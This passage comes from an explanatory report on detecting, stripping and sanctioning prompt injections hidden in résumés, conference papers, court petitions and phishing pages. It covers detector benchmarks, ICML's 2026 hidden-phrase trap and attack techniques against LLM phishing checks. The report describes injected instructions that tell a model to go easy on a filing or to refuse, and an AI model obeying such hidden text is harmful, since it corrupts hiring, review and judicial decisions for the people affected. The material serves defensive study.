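| Tool | Recall | Precision | Tampered résumés found | Résumés flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87% | 0.9% | 87 | about 9,700 |
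| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% | 7 | 12 |
| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% | 5 | 11 |

DataSentinel had high recall, but it flagged nearly every résumé. A recruiter would have to check about 9,700 of the 10,000 résumés to find 87 of the 100 that had been tampered with. The tool's precision was slightly below the 1% that random selection would give, so a résumé it passed was more likely to have been tampered with than one it flagged.

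PromptArmor and PromptGuard raised only five or six false alarms each, but missed more than nine in ten tampered résumés. Their low recall is roughly as expected for tools that recognise only instructions, since instructions made up 9.5% of the tampering detected in the matching product. However, the test put the text-based tools at a disadvantage because all 100 tampered résumés were ones that both visual detectors had caught. This excluded any visible instructions that the text-based tools might have found and the visual detectors missed.

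The Hybrid Cascade Detector's precision of 86.1% also depends on how common tampering is. It wrongly flagged an estimated 110 of roughly 61,300 untampered résumés, a false-positive rate of about 0.18%. If only one document in 1,000 were tampered with and nothing else changed, precision would fall to about a third. Where tampering is rare, most flags from even a good detector are therefore likely to be wrong.

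### Innocent hidden text

The two résumé detectors made different kinds of mistake. The Hybrid Cascade Detector usually erred by flagging text that was hard to see but had an innocent purpose, such as decorative words in the background colour, watermark fragments left by file-conversion programs, and headers or footers with unusual formatting. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer's mistakes were often hallucinations, in which it flagged visible text as hidden. A person can spot a hallucination by looking at the page, but has to judge what the text is for when the detector flags a leftover watermark.

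Searchable scans and accessible documents can also cause false positives. The words in a scan's invisible text layer also appear in the image, so comparing the page with the extracted text should find a match, though errors in the original text recognition could create false differences. Alternative text, which describes an image for people who cannot see it, may have no visible counterpart. If an extraction program includes it, the comparison will flag it as hidden.

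The purpose of such text is not always clear from its content. Suppose an applicant adds a professional certificate's badge to a résumé and names the certificate in the image's alt text. The extracted text then includes a qualification that does not appear as text on the page. Zhang and colleagues found hidden credentials among the résumés they classed as tampered, and a reviewer who saw only the excerpt might not be able to tell these from a badge's alt text. The reviewer would also need to see where on the page the text belongs.

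Hidden text that came with a template is harder to classify. According to Kingery, free templates for generating hidden prompts are in circulation. Even if an applicant did not know the template contained hidden text, that text exists to influence software, so a reviewer would be right to count the flag as correct. The detector's precision of 86.1% is therefore the share of flagged files that contain such text, and the share of flagged applicants who meant to cheat could be lower.

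In peer review, conference organisers may have added the hidden text themselves to catch reviewers who use chatbots. A tool that screens the papers afterwards could attribute these traps to the authors. Gharami and colleagues propose a similar trap, but have the editor add it only after the paper has passed screening. This avoids the problem within one journal's pipeline, though a reviewer's own software could still find the trap later.

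### False alarms on unfamiliar text

Text classifiers also raise false alarms when harmless text resembles an attack or has an unfamiliar format. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured false alarms caused by resemblance to attacks, using 1,472 harmless prompts, most of them about security, system instructions or the behaviour of language models. Shire and Kim took 872 prompts from public collections and wrote the other 600. A second person labelled 200 of the prompts without seeing the original labels and agreed on 199.

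Their best detector scored above 0.98 on the usual measure, F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It nevertheless flagged 31% of the harmless prompts from public collections and 48% of those that Shire and Kim had written. It flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless texts, but even that rate would be too high for most résumé screening. More than half of the examples used to calculate the F1 score were attacks. If only 1% of documents were tampered with, a false-positive rate of 1.2% would limit precision to about 45%.

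Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. In one training run, 32% of the harmless prompts received scores of 0.9 or higher, so even a threshold of 0.9 would have flagged them. Shire and Kim also tried every threshold for three detectors over five training runs, but none reduced false positives on the public prompts to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above. Training on additional harmless examples about security nearly eliminated the errors on prompts the researchers had written, but many errors remained on the public prompts.

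These prompts were meant to be difficult, so the rates do not predict how many ordinary résumés a detector would flag. They do suggest that a detector may wrongly flag a security engineer who lists experience with prompt injection, or a researcher who submits a paper about it. Two of the detectors also wrongly flagged about 25% of texts from the European Court of Human Rights, against about 1% of financial texts and almost no medical ones. One of the two rates for legal texts varied widely between training runs, but a court considering such a detector would still need to test it on filings first.

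Format can cause false positives even when the subject is mundane. Liu tested detectors on harmless tool outputs, the records that software returns when an AI agent looks something up or carries out an action. To collect them, he ran the correct actions for two sets of simulated tasks without adding any attack. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of the tool outputs in one set and 66.9% in the other. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change.

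A record's format explains part of this. When Liu removed the field names from one set of records, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught hardly changed. Many hiring pipelines convert résumés into structured records with fields for skills and education, so a detector might flag an applicant's words only after conversion.

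A detector's good result on one kind of document is weak evidence of how well it will do on another. In Zhang and colleagues' test, PromptGuard wrongly flagged about six of 9,900 résumés. In Liu's test, the original version of Prompt Guard flagged 31.9% of the harmless tool outputs in the first set. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two studies ran it.

Detection rates transferred just as poorly. With thresholds that limited false positives to 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in the first set of tool outputs. Its training data included 1,116 examples from the email benchmark. The training data also included short prompts containing most of the attacks that Liu used in the second set of tool outputs, but PIGuard caught these attacks no more often than attacks it had never seen (52.1% against 55.8%).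 It had apparently learned to recognise injected emails more than injections in general.

Newer detectors can have low false-positive rates. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on text resembling tool outputs, flagged 0.0% and 0.7% of the harmless records in the two sets and caught 82.2% and 100% of the attacks at the 1% limit. On the benchmark of emails, tables and code, it caught only 37.7% of the attacks. An employer or journal would do better to test a detector on its own past documents than to choose the one with the best published score.

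### What a location adds to a flag

If a detector returns only a score for the whole document, the operator can exclude the document, let it through, or ask a person to search for the problem. If the detector also locates the suspicious text, the operator can instead delete only that text, show it to the submitter, or run the decision with and without it to see whether it changes the result.

Locating the injected text also makes quarantined documents easier to review. For each flagged résumé, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers went directly to the reported excerpt and checked whether it was visible and what it was for. For résumés without a reported excerpt, they had to compare the entire extracted text with the page, which took more effort. A reviewer who receives only a score has to make the same comparison, and may read the hidden text without recognising it as injected if it is a plausible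 list of skills.

Some methods cannot provide a location because of how they work. Gharami and colleagues propose making small changes to the input, such as paraphrasing it, and measuring how much the model's answer y changes across k altered versions:

instability = (1/k) × Σ d(y, yⱼ)

Here d is the difference between the original answer and the answer to version j. They expect injected documents to produce less stable answers, but the score does not identify which sentence was injected. That expectation is doubtful because an effective injection could make answers more stable. The hidden line in Choi and colleagues' experiment made the models' recommendations almost unanimous.

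Text classifiers can locate injected text only roughly, by scoring a document in pieces. A piece of 512 tokens can cover most of a résumé page, so deleting it could remove much of the applicant's legitimate text along with the injected sentence. The visual methods are more exact. The Hybrid Cascade Detector reports the excerpts that its rules found in the PDF, and PhantomLint marks spans of suspicious text and merges those that touch or overlap. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer also returns excerpts, but a vision-language model writes them and sometimes reports visible text as hidden. A pipeline that deleted those excerpts without checking them against the page could remove an applicant's real qualifications.

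An operator can also know where the injected text is without using that information. Gharami and colleagues' design measures the difference between extracted text and OCR separately for each block of a paper, so it can identify the block that caused the alarm. But its final rule rejects the entire paper if any block's difference exceeds the threshold.

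## Removing the whole document

Exclusion is the simplest response to build because nobody has to locate the injected text within the document. The model never reads the file, so the text cannot affect its output. But exclusion also removes the submitter's legitimate content. How much harm this does depends on how the organisation removes the document and what happens to the case afterwards.

The least visible form of removal is silent dropping, in which the pipeline discards the file and nobody tells the submitter why. An applicant whose résumé is dropped gets a standard rejection or no reply, and so has no reason to suspect an error and cannot correct one. When an organisation instead rejects a document as a penalty, it states its reason and may also reject the submitter's other documents.

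An organisation can also return the document and ask for a clean copy, which it then considers in the normal way. This suits an applicant who used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text, provided the organisation shows the applicant the excerpt. Someone who hid the instructions deliberately loses only time, and learns that the screening works. In 2026, a Connecticut court imposed a permanent version of this arrangement on a plaintiff without a lawyer who had hidden instructions to AI systems in tiny white type. According to QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026), the judge ordered the plaintiff to file all documents on paper and in person. The plaintiff kept access to the court but could no longer hide text from it this way, because white type does not show on white paper.

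Quarantine has the same effect as silent dropping if nobody looks at the document before the vacancy closes. One Brazilian protocol holds back the model's output instead of the document. CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026), a note from the state courts of Acre, adopts a set of instructions that court staff paste into a chatbot before giving it any case documents. The instructions tell the model to warn the user about signs of injection and, if the signs are serious, to withhold its draft until the user confirms. But the same model reads the injected text and issues the warning, so text that takes control of the model could also suppress the warning.

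### What happens when nobody decides

Removing a document from a pipeline leaves the case with its default outcome, which is the result when nobody makes a decision. This default varies by type of decision.

| Document | Default outcome if the pipeline drops it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | The applicant does not get the job | Other applicants |
| Research paper | The conference does not publish it | Other authors, slightly |
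| Claimant's petition to a court | The claim does not go ahead | The defendant |
| Web page under a phishing check | People can still visit the page | Whoever runs the page |
| Social media post under review | The post stays online | Whoever wrote the post |
| Payment under a fraud check | The payment goes through | The fraudster, if there is one |
| One of many web pages retrieved to answer a question | The answer relies on the other pages | Usually nobody |

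Excluding a document with injected instructions stops applicants, authors and claimants from getting the favourable decision they need. But it helps fraudsters, who want to avoid a decision. If a fraud check skipped every document with injected text, a fraudster could evade it with text that triggered the screening, even if that text could not fool the model.

An organisation can change these defaults. In the table, pages, posts and payments go through unless a check stops them. A platform that publishes nothing before approval has the opposite default, so a dropped post stays offline. A bank that excludes tampered documents from its fraud check can likewise hold the payment until a person has examined it, so that the check fails closed rather than open.

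The effect of removing a document also depends on how much of the evidence it contains. A résumé is often all an employer knows about an applicant, but a model that answers a question from ten retrieved web pages can usually lose one without much effect, since the others contain similar information. Similarly, an employer that finds injected text in a reference letter can disregard the letter and still consider the application.

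Dropping a page can do harm, though. The page may be the only one that contains a particular fact, or it may have a comment section open to anyone. A company that disliked a critical article could then post injected text in a comment, and a pipeline that dropped tampered pages would remove the article from the evidence.

### Tampering as evidence in phishing detection

A phishing page imitates the login page of a trusted company to steal passwords. Some detectors now ask a language model whether a page is genuine, which gives the page's creator a reason to include text addressed to the model. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested such text on imitation login pages for ten well-known brands. They placed each of 25 messages separately in each of eight locations on a page, making 2,000 test pages, and gave each model the page's code, a screenshot and the web address.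 Without injected text, every model identified every page as phishing.

The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the model's answer was not "phishing", even if the model refused to answer or answered in a format that the next program could not read. This is the right measure for an automated check, because a check without a usable verdict may not block the page. Three of the five main attack techniques relied on such failures. One tried to provoke a refusal, one to corrupt the format of the answer, and one to exhaust the model with pointless work. A detector that dropped tampered pages would also produce no verdict on them, which is the result all three techniques aimed for.

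Koide and colleagues' defence, InjectDefuser, still gives the model the page, but encloses its content in markers that an attacker cannot predict. It tells the model to ignore any directives inside the markers and treat those directives only as evidence about the page. It can also supply a list of the brand's real web addresses. A final step checks the answer's format and treats serious errors as possible signs of manipulation. The table compares this defence with a minimal prompt that only asks whether the page is phishing. The false-alarm figures come from 250 ordinary, little-known websites.

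| Model | Successful attacks: minimal prompt | Successful attacks: InjectDefuser | False alarms: minimal prompt | False alarms: InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The defence stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-5 without adding false alarms. It also made Gemma 3 harder to fool, but led it to label a quarter of the honest sites as phishing. Llama 4 Maverick remained easy to fool. The defence protected GPT-5 less well on real phishing pages than on imitations. When the researchers added injected text to 25 real pages, the text fooled GPT-5 in 8.9% of cases with the defence and 52.0% with the minimal prompt. With the defence, the text fooled the other three models no more often on the real pages than on the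 imitations. All four models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to current models.

Telling the model to treat the injected text as evidence leaves open how much weight the text deserves. That depends on how much more common such text is on phishing pages than on honest ones:

odds of phishing after finding the text = odds before × (share of phishing pages with such text / share of honest pages with such text)

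Suppose that 10% of the pages a detector checks are phishing, and that hidden instructions appear on 5% of phishing pages and 0.1% of legitimate ones. Finding hidden instructions then raises the odds that a page is phishing from 1:9 to 50:9, a probability of about 85%. If 1% of legitimate pages contained similar text, perhaps because their owners wanted chatbots to describe a product in a certain way, the probability would be only about 36%, which would justify checking the page more closely but not labelling it as phishing.

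The same reasoning explains why tampering should count for less in hiring. A phishing detector is meant to identify deceptive pages, and hidden text written to vouch for a page is direct evidence of deception. An employer mainly wants to know whether an applicant can do the job. A hidden list of skills is weak evidence of that either way, unless the job requires unusual honesty and the employer knows the applicant wrote the list.

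### ICML's rule against prompt injection

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) uses exclusion as a penalty. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection, which it defines as inserting specially crafted text into a paper "with the intention to manipulate LLMs" (large language models), for example to get a favourable review. A violation can lead to desk rejection, meaning rejection without a decision on the paper's merits. The penalty can cover all submissions by the same author, even if not every author knew about the injected text. The conference also keeps a list of people who have violated its standards and may share it with other conferences and journals.

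*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) warns that the organisers may reject every paper by any author of an offending paper. The warning is aimed especially at leaders of research groups, whose names appear on many papers. If a paper with injected text has five authors, and each has three other submissions that none of the others share, the organisers could reject 16 papers because of one hidden sentence. The 15 other papers may have co-authors who have never seen the first.

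ICML requires the submitting author to make sure that all co-authors have seen and approved the final version. This makes joint responsibility reasonable for errors that a careful reader could find, but a co-author who reads the whole PDF will still not see a line of white text. The rule does give senior researchers a reason to extract and check the text before submission, but it also penalises people for missing text that its writer deliberately hid. The wording allows leniency, since rejection is possible rather than automatic and the conference promises to investigate suspected violations.

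Authors who hide requests for praise in their papers can reply that a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may already have broken the rules. ICML's organisers have answered by comparing the hidden requests to bribery. An author who offers a reviewer money for a good review is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer should refuse it. The comparison works well on this point, because one person's breach does not excuse another's. It also explains why an injection deserves a penalty even if it fails.

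The comparison with bribery is weaker for identifying the culprit. People who offer bribes know they are doing it, whereas an author can submit a hidden prompt that a colleague or a template put there. The comparison also assumes that an influenced reviewer has done something wrong. In 2026, ICML let some reviewers use models to understand papers and polish their reviews. An author who hid a prompt asking for praise would be deceiving reviewers who were following the rules, which is arguably worse than offering them a bribe they could recognise and refuse.

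Some authors defend hidden prompts as traps that expose reviewers who use models against the rules. Lin rejected this defence for the requests for praise that he found, and the incentives support his conclusion. A trap is useful only if the author reports the reviewers it exposes, but an author who receives a favourable review has a strong incentive not to report it. A favourable review is also poor evidence that a chatbot wrote it, because human reviewers praise papers too.

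The Connecticut plaintiff offered a similar excuse, claiming to have been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen, according to EDRM's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (2026). But the hidden text directed any model that read it to agree with the filing. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the judge was not persuaded. He compared the hidden text to a private communication with the court, since the opposing lawyer could neither see it nor respond.

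A neutral trap is easier to defend. The hidden instruction that Murray found, for example, asked only for a particular phrase in the review. Such a trap could still fall under ICML's definition, because its author intends to manipulate a model. Conference organisers are better placed to set these traps, because they know which reviewers have agreed not to use models and have no stake in whether a particular paper gets a good review.

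### Hidden text in every ICML 2026 submission

ICML's organisers set such a trap themselves in 2026. Reviewers worked under either Policy A, which banned language models, or Policy B, which allowed them for limited purposes. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught reviewers who broke the ban. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, randomly drew two for each paper, and hid text in the paper's PDF instructing any model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by coincidence. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

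The organisers identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. A person checked every case to make sure the review was not merely mentioning the hidden text. The organisers put the probability of having wrongly flagged even one review at 0.0001. They probably missed many more violations, since the method mostly catches reviewers who give a chatbot the PDF and copy its answer without editing it.

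The conference then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers had broken the ban. Every submission must have a nominated reciprocal reviewer, usually one of its authors, who reviews other people's papers in return. The organisers first wrote that the 497 papers belonged to all 506 reviewers, but later corrected the number to 398. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so for the same violation they lost their flagged reviews but no papers.

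The organisers rejected each of the 497 papers because one of its authors had broken the reviewing policy, not because of the paper itself or hidden text in it. Some of the papers already had a full set of reviews. The organisers said they were judging only whether the reviewers had kept to the policy, not the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Co-authors who had reviewed nothing also lost their papers.

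The episode also shows that automatic exclusion can go badly wrong when someone other than the submitter has added the text. If 497 papers were about 2% of submissions, ICML received roughly 25,000. Every PDF it sent to reviewers contained an instruction to a language model, so a rule that excluded every tampered file at that stage would have rejected every paper under review. A reviewer under Policy B who checked a paper for injected text before giving it to a model could have found the organisers' instruction and reported the authors for it. Only the organisers could have cleared up the misunderstanding, because only they knew which phrases they had assigned to the paper.

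### A petition that the court kept

Courts can punish an injection with other penalties and leave the document in place. In the best-known example, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers in May 2026 over a hidden instruction in the petition that opened their client's case. The instruction, in white text on a white background, was for any AI system to respond to the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents.

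The lawyers' client, a machine operator who had worked on a farm, was claiming overtime and other payments. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* reports that Galileu, the AI tool used by Brazil's labour courts, raised an alert and blocked the suspicious content. A person then took over. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* says the judge reached his decision after human verification. In practice, this quarantined the content from automated processing without affecting the worker's right to a judgment.

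The court kept the petition, decided the case and granted part of what the worker had asked for. It ordered his lawyers to pay 10% of the amount at stake, about R$84,250, which was half the legal maximum. According to *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026), the judge did not punish the worker because drafting a petition is exclusively a lawyer's job. Throwing out the petition would have mainly harmed the worker, who, as the judge saw it, had no part in writing it.

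The injected text probably had no effect on the outcome. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, explains that the employer never defended the case, so there was no response for the instruction to weaken. The judge acknowledged that the text had caused no concrete harm, but held that the offence was complete as soon as the lawyers filed the document. The lawyers denied trying to influence him. O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA* reports that they said the text was meant for the opposing lawyers' reply. The wording fits that account, since it asks the model to contest the petition. But this would still have been an attempt to sabotage the opponent's defence, a possibility the judge had mentioned himself.

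The Connecticut judge followed the same pattern and ruled on the motion that contained the hidden text. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* says that he worked from a printed copy and denied the motion on its merits. The plaintiff received a separate sanction for the hidden text. Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reports that the judge cited the Brazilian ruling because there were no American decisions on the subject. Someone at the court had noticed the injection, and 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the court does not use AI to process documents.

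Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), a law firm article, presents the Brazilian case as a warning to American employers. Employers can't copy the court's remedy, because they can't fine an applicant and usually have no professional body to complain to. Refusing the application is almost the only penalty available to them, which makes it tempting to exclude the application both to keep the injected text out of the decision and to punish the applicant. A court can keep the text out by reading the visible petition, and punish the person with a fine.

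### When the submitter did not write the text

Even a court that punishes people separately from their documents can punish the wrong person. Within days of the ruling in Parauapebas, the Pará bar association suspended both lawyers for 30 days. One of them said that she was a former partner of the other, worked only in other areas of law and had not seen the case file before the judgment. Veja's *Justiça* later reported that she had got her suspension reversed because she had not acted in the case. Her name on the petition had been enough for a suspension, but it did not show that she had written the hidden line.

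In September 2026, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer R$5,000 for a hidden instruction in a filing (Maia, 2026, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*). Folha Popular's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* reports the lawyer's defence that he had only filed a document another lawyer had prepared. Moraes rejected his claim that he did not know what it contained, according to Rondônia Digital's *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados*. Holding lawyers responsible for what they sign is reasonable, but it does not establish who wrote the text. The hidden line told the model to refuse commands and did not ask for a particular ruling, so its purpose is less clear than that of a request to allow an appeal.

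Rondônia Digital's article, which promotes a company's detection tool, also warns that templates from the internet and drafts by other people can carry hidden commands into a lawyer's own filing. The same could happen to a job applicant whose résumé passes through a recruitment agency. Someone able to edit a rival's file before submission could even add hidden commands on purpose to get the file automatically excluded.

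Courts also disagree about whether the client should pay. According to Rondônia Digital, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice fined a municipality 10% of the value of its case because an appeal signed by its attorney contained a hidden command. In Parauapebas, the client, a farm worker, paid nothing. A municipality may have more control over its attorney than a farm worker has over his lawyers, which could justify the difference, but a detector that finds white text in a PDF can't determine how much control the client had.

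Asking the submitter takes little effort and can reveal more. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), guidance from the courts of Minas Gerais, suggests that a judge should ask the party whether the filing contains a hidden prompt, and warn of the consequences, before imposing a fine for contempt. It then lists fines and referrals to the bar association and prosecutors, but not striking out the filing.

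The guidance is less careful elsewhere. It separates careless use of AI, such as citing a case that a chatbot invented, from prompt injection, which it describes as inherently intentional. That leaves no category for a lawyer who unknowingly files someone else's hidden text. The guidance also offers judges a defensive prompt for their own AI tools. If the model finds an injection, the prompt instructs it to name the party and the lawyer and to draft a section imposing the maximum fine. A judge who followed all of this advice would have a draft penalty before asking the party anything.

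## Stripping the injected text and keeping the rest

The court in Parauapebas kept the petition, disregarded the hidden line and decided the case on the visible text. Stripping does much the same automatically. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to prefer stripping to exclusion. A system that only detects injected text can't finish its task once it finds some, so anyone who can add text to a document can stop the system from processing it.

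A stripping method takes a document d and returns a document d′. It can fail by leaving injected text in d′ or by deleting legitimate text. Researchers have measured the first failure far more thoroughly than the second. They have worked mostly with encyclopaedia passages, web pages and emails, so the effect on a résumé must largely be inferred from how each method works.

### Deleting sentences or one matching span

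Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, compared two simple methods. They took 900 examples from each of two question-answering collections, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and gave every example five parts:

(p, d, a, x, y)

Here p is a question, d a clean document, a the correct answer, x an injected instruction, and y a phrase that appears in the model's response if the model has obeyed x. The instructions called for advertising, propaganda or phishing-style links. The researchers placed them at the start, middle or end of the document and presented them in five styles, one of which is written as if the model had already finished its task.

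The first method, sentence removal, splits the document into sentences, classifies each one as clean (0) or injected (1), and joins the clean ones together:

[s₁, s₂, …, sₖ] = split(d)

d′ = join(all sᵢ with f(sᵢ) = 0)

The classifier f was trained on whole documents rather than single sentences, and this affected the results. DeBERTa, a small model, was better than Qwen2-1.5B at flagging tampered documents but worse at identifying the injected sentence.

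The second method, extraction, uses a model trained to copy out the injected instruction. The training gives extra weight to the first and last tokens, so that the model learns where an instruction begins and ends:

loss = −[log P(first token) + average log P(all tokens) + log P(last token)]

A program then finds the longest run of text that occurs in both the copy and the document, and deletes it:

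d′ = d − longest common substring(extract(d), d)

The program deletes only one continuous run of matching words, so a small copying error can leave part of the instruction in the document. If the model copies a 20-word instruction but gets the eighth word wrong, the program deletes the last 12 words and leaves the first eight.

Chen and colleagues trained the models on SQuAD and tested removal on TriviaQA. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of injected instructions removed across the five styles.

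| Method and model | Start of document | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence removal, Qwen2-1.5B | 96–98% | 95–98% | 97–99% |
| Sentence removal, DeBERTa | 80–100% | 97–100% | 83–100% |
| Extraction, Qwen2-1.5B | 62–94% | 42–91% | 95–100% |
| Extraction, Llama-3.2-3B | 43–88% | 42–88% | 75–97% |

Sentence removal with Qwen2-1.5B left about 1 to 5% of the instructions in place, wherever they appeared in the document. Extraction with Qwen2-1.5B did almost as well at the end of a document, but with either model extraction could miss more than half of the instructions in the middle. It did worst on instructions written as if the task were already finished, a style that was not in the training data. Extraction works best at the end of a document, which is also where undefended models were most likely to obey the same instructions.

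Models do not always follow an instruction that survives stripping. Chen and colleagues built a filter in which DeBERTa checks the whole document and the removal step runs only if DeBERTa flags it. With sentence removal, the three models they tested followed fewer than 1% of the injected instructions in 33 of 45 combinations of model, position and style. In the worst combination, the model followed 17%, compared with 96% without a defence. With extraction, the worst figure was 44%.

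These rates don't capture a weakness of sentence removal on résumés, which contain few sentences. Text extraction turns headings, dates and bullet points into fragments, often without full stops, so a splitter may join a hidden instruction to the visible line before it, and removal then deletes both. Chen and colleagues' DeBERTa classifier also raised more false alarms on unfamiliar text. It flagged none of the clean SQuAD documents, which resembled its training data, but 12.4% of the clean TriviaQA documents, which are less fluent than SQuAD's but more fluent than a résumé.

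### From answering questions to ranking people

Chen and colleagues tested whether stripping damages clean documents by asking three models questions about them. The models answered 77.8%, 77.9% and 80.1% of the questions correctly without stripping, and 78.0%, 77.8% and 80.0% with the sentence-removal filter. These differences amount to one or two answers out of 900. The researchers conclude that removal rarely eliminates essential information.

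That conclusion holds for the test they ran, but most of the documents probably passed through unchanged. The removal step runs only on flagged documents, so a false-positive rate of 12.4% would mean that nearly 790 of the 900 were not altered. Gains and losses can also cancel in the totals. If stripping makes three correct answers wrong and three other answers become correct by chance, accuracy stays the same. In a ranking, however, one applicant's chance gain does not make up for another's lost qualification.

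A question usually has its answer in one place, whereas a score draws on many. Suppose that a résumé has 40 lines and that stripping wrongly deletes one of them at random. A question that depends on one line has a 1 in 40 chance of losing its answer. Now suppose that a pipeline checks ten criteria, about the number in Akdemir and Levy's test data, and that a different line supports each of them. The chance that the deletion removes the only evidence for one of the criteria is

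10 / 40 = 25%

In a close contest, a deletion that affects no criterion could still change an applicant's position. Adding one sentence of praise could do this in Baxi and colleagues' experiment. Removing a sentence might matter as much, but they did not test that.

An employer could measure the damage directly by stripping untampered résumés, one at a time, and ranking the pool again:

rank shift = |rank after stripping − rank before stripping|

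Since models don't always give the same ranking twice, the employer would also need to rank the unaltered pool repeatedly and compare the two sets of shifts. The largest shifts matter as much as the average, because a method that moves one applicant from third place to thirtieth does that person serious harm even if the other 99 barely move.

### Obeying the instruction in order to find it

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the document to a separate model with an order to follow any instructions in it, whereas most defences try to stop a model from following injected instructions. The separate model produces a single token, and the software then measures which parts of the document influenced that token most.

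The measurement uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. A model computes these weights in many layers, each with several parallel units called heads. For token k, PISanitizer averages the weights over the H heads in each layer and takes the highest layer average:

sₖ = max over layers l of [(1/H) × Σₕ aₖ(l, h)]

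The software smooths these scores along the document, finds the peaks, and groups nearby peaks, since an instruction normally occupies several consecutive tokens. If the highest peak exceeds a threshold, the software deletes the group containing it. Otherwise, it leaves the document unchanged. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several injections.

Geng and colleagues tested this on six sets of long-document tasks, including question answering, summarising and code completion. An instruction that succeeded in up to 100% of cases without a defence succeeded in no more than 4% after stripping. At the level of tokens, PISanitizer deleted 90% of the injected text on average, and 80% of what it deleted was injected. For an injected instruction of 40 tokens, these averages would mean:

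injected tokens deleted = 40 × 0.90 = 36

all tokens deleted = 36 / 0.80 = 45

The nine other tokens, perhaps seven words, are legitimate text. Losing them matters little in a government report, but in a résumé they could be a job title and its dates. Scores fell most on code completion, where every word matters, from 0.42 on clean documents to between 0.35 and 0.40 on documents that PISanitizer had stripped of an injection. Scores on short texts, which are closer in length to a résumé, also fell slightly, for example from 0.92 to 0.86 on a version of SQuAD.

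Documents without injected text lost only 0.81 tokens on average, but a few may have lost many more. The average would be almost the same if one document in 20 lost 16 tokens and the others lost none.

Zhong and colleagues also use attention, but they train a detector to recognise injected tokens from the attention patterns of the model that performs the task. The detector scores each token, and the software averages each score with those of neighbouring tokens and deletes the tokens it classifies as injected. The system reports the whole document as tampered with only if it contains a long enough run of such tokens. The published procedure deletes tokens in either case, so a document reported as clean can still lose a few words. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies that sell closed models generally do not provide. PISanitizer avoids this requirement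 by cleaning the text with a small open model and passing the result to any other model.

Geng and colleagues compared PISanitizer with three other methods that remove text. PromptArmor prompts a general-purpose model to find and delete the injection, PromptLocate searches the document piece by piece with a detector, and DataFilter uses a model trained to return the document without the injection. In one task, a model read 30 paragraphs and had to identify which of them a given summary described. The table shows how often the model chose correctly on this task when the documents were clean, and how often it followed injected instructions across all six sets of tasks.

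| Method | Correct paragraph chosen, clean documents | Injected instructions obeyed, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27–97% |
| PromptArmor | 100% | 24–75% |
| PromptLocate | 27% | 0–5% |
| DataFilter | 33% | 0–30% |
| PISanitizer | 100% | 0–1% |

Of the six tasks, choosing one paragraph from 30 is the most like choosing among applicants, and PromptLocate did the most harm there. It lowered the summarising score on clean government reports only from 0.34 to 0.29, so a test of summaries alone would have made it look nearly harmless. The harm came from its detector, DataSentinel, which flagged every clean document in these tests and nearly every résumé in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Geng and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and wrote their own version of PromptArmor, so those methods' developers might have got better results.

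All of these tests used injected instructions. A hidden list of skills contains no instructions, so there is no reason to expect its attention scores in PISanitizer to stand out.

### Removing what does not fit the task

Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, look for sentences that conflict with the task the operator has set. Their method, SONAR, uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For a task I and a sentence sᵢ, SONAR calculates two quantities:

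aᵢ = P(I implies sᵢ) − P(I contradicts sᵢ)

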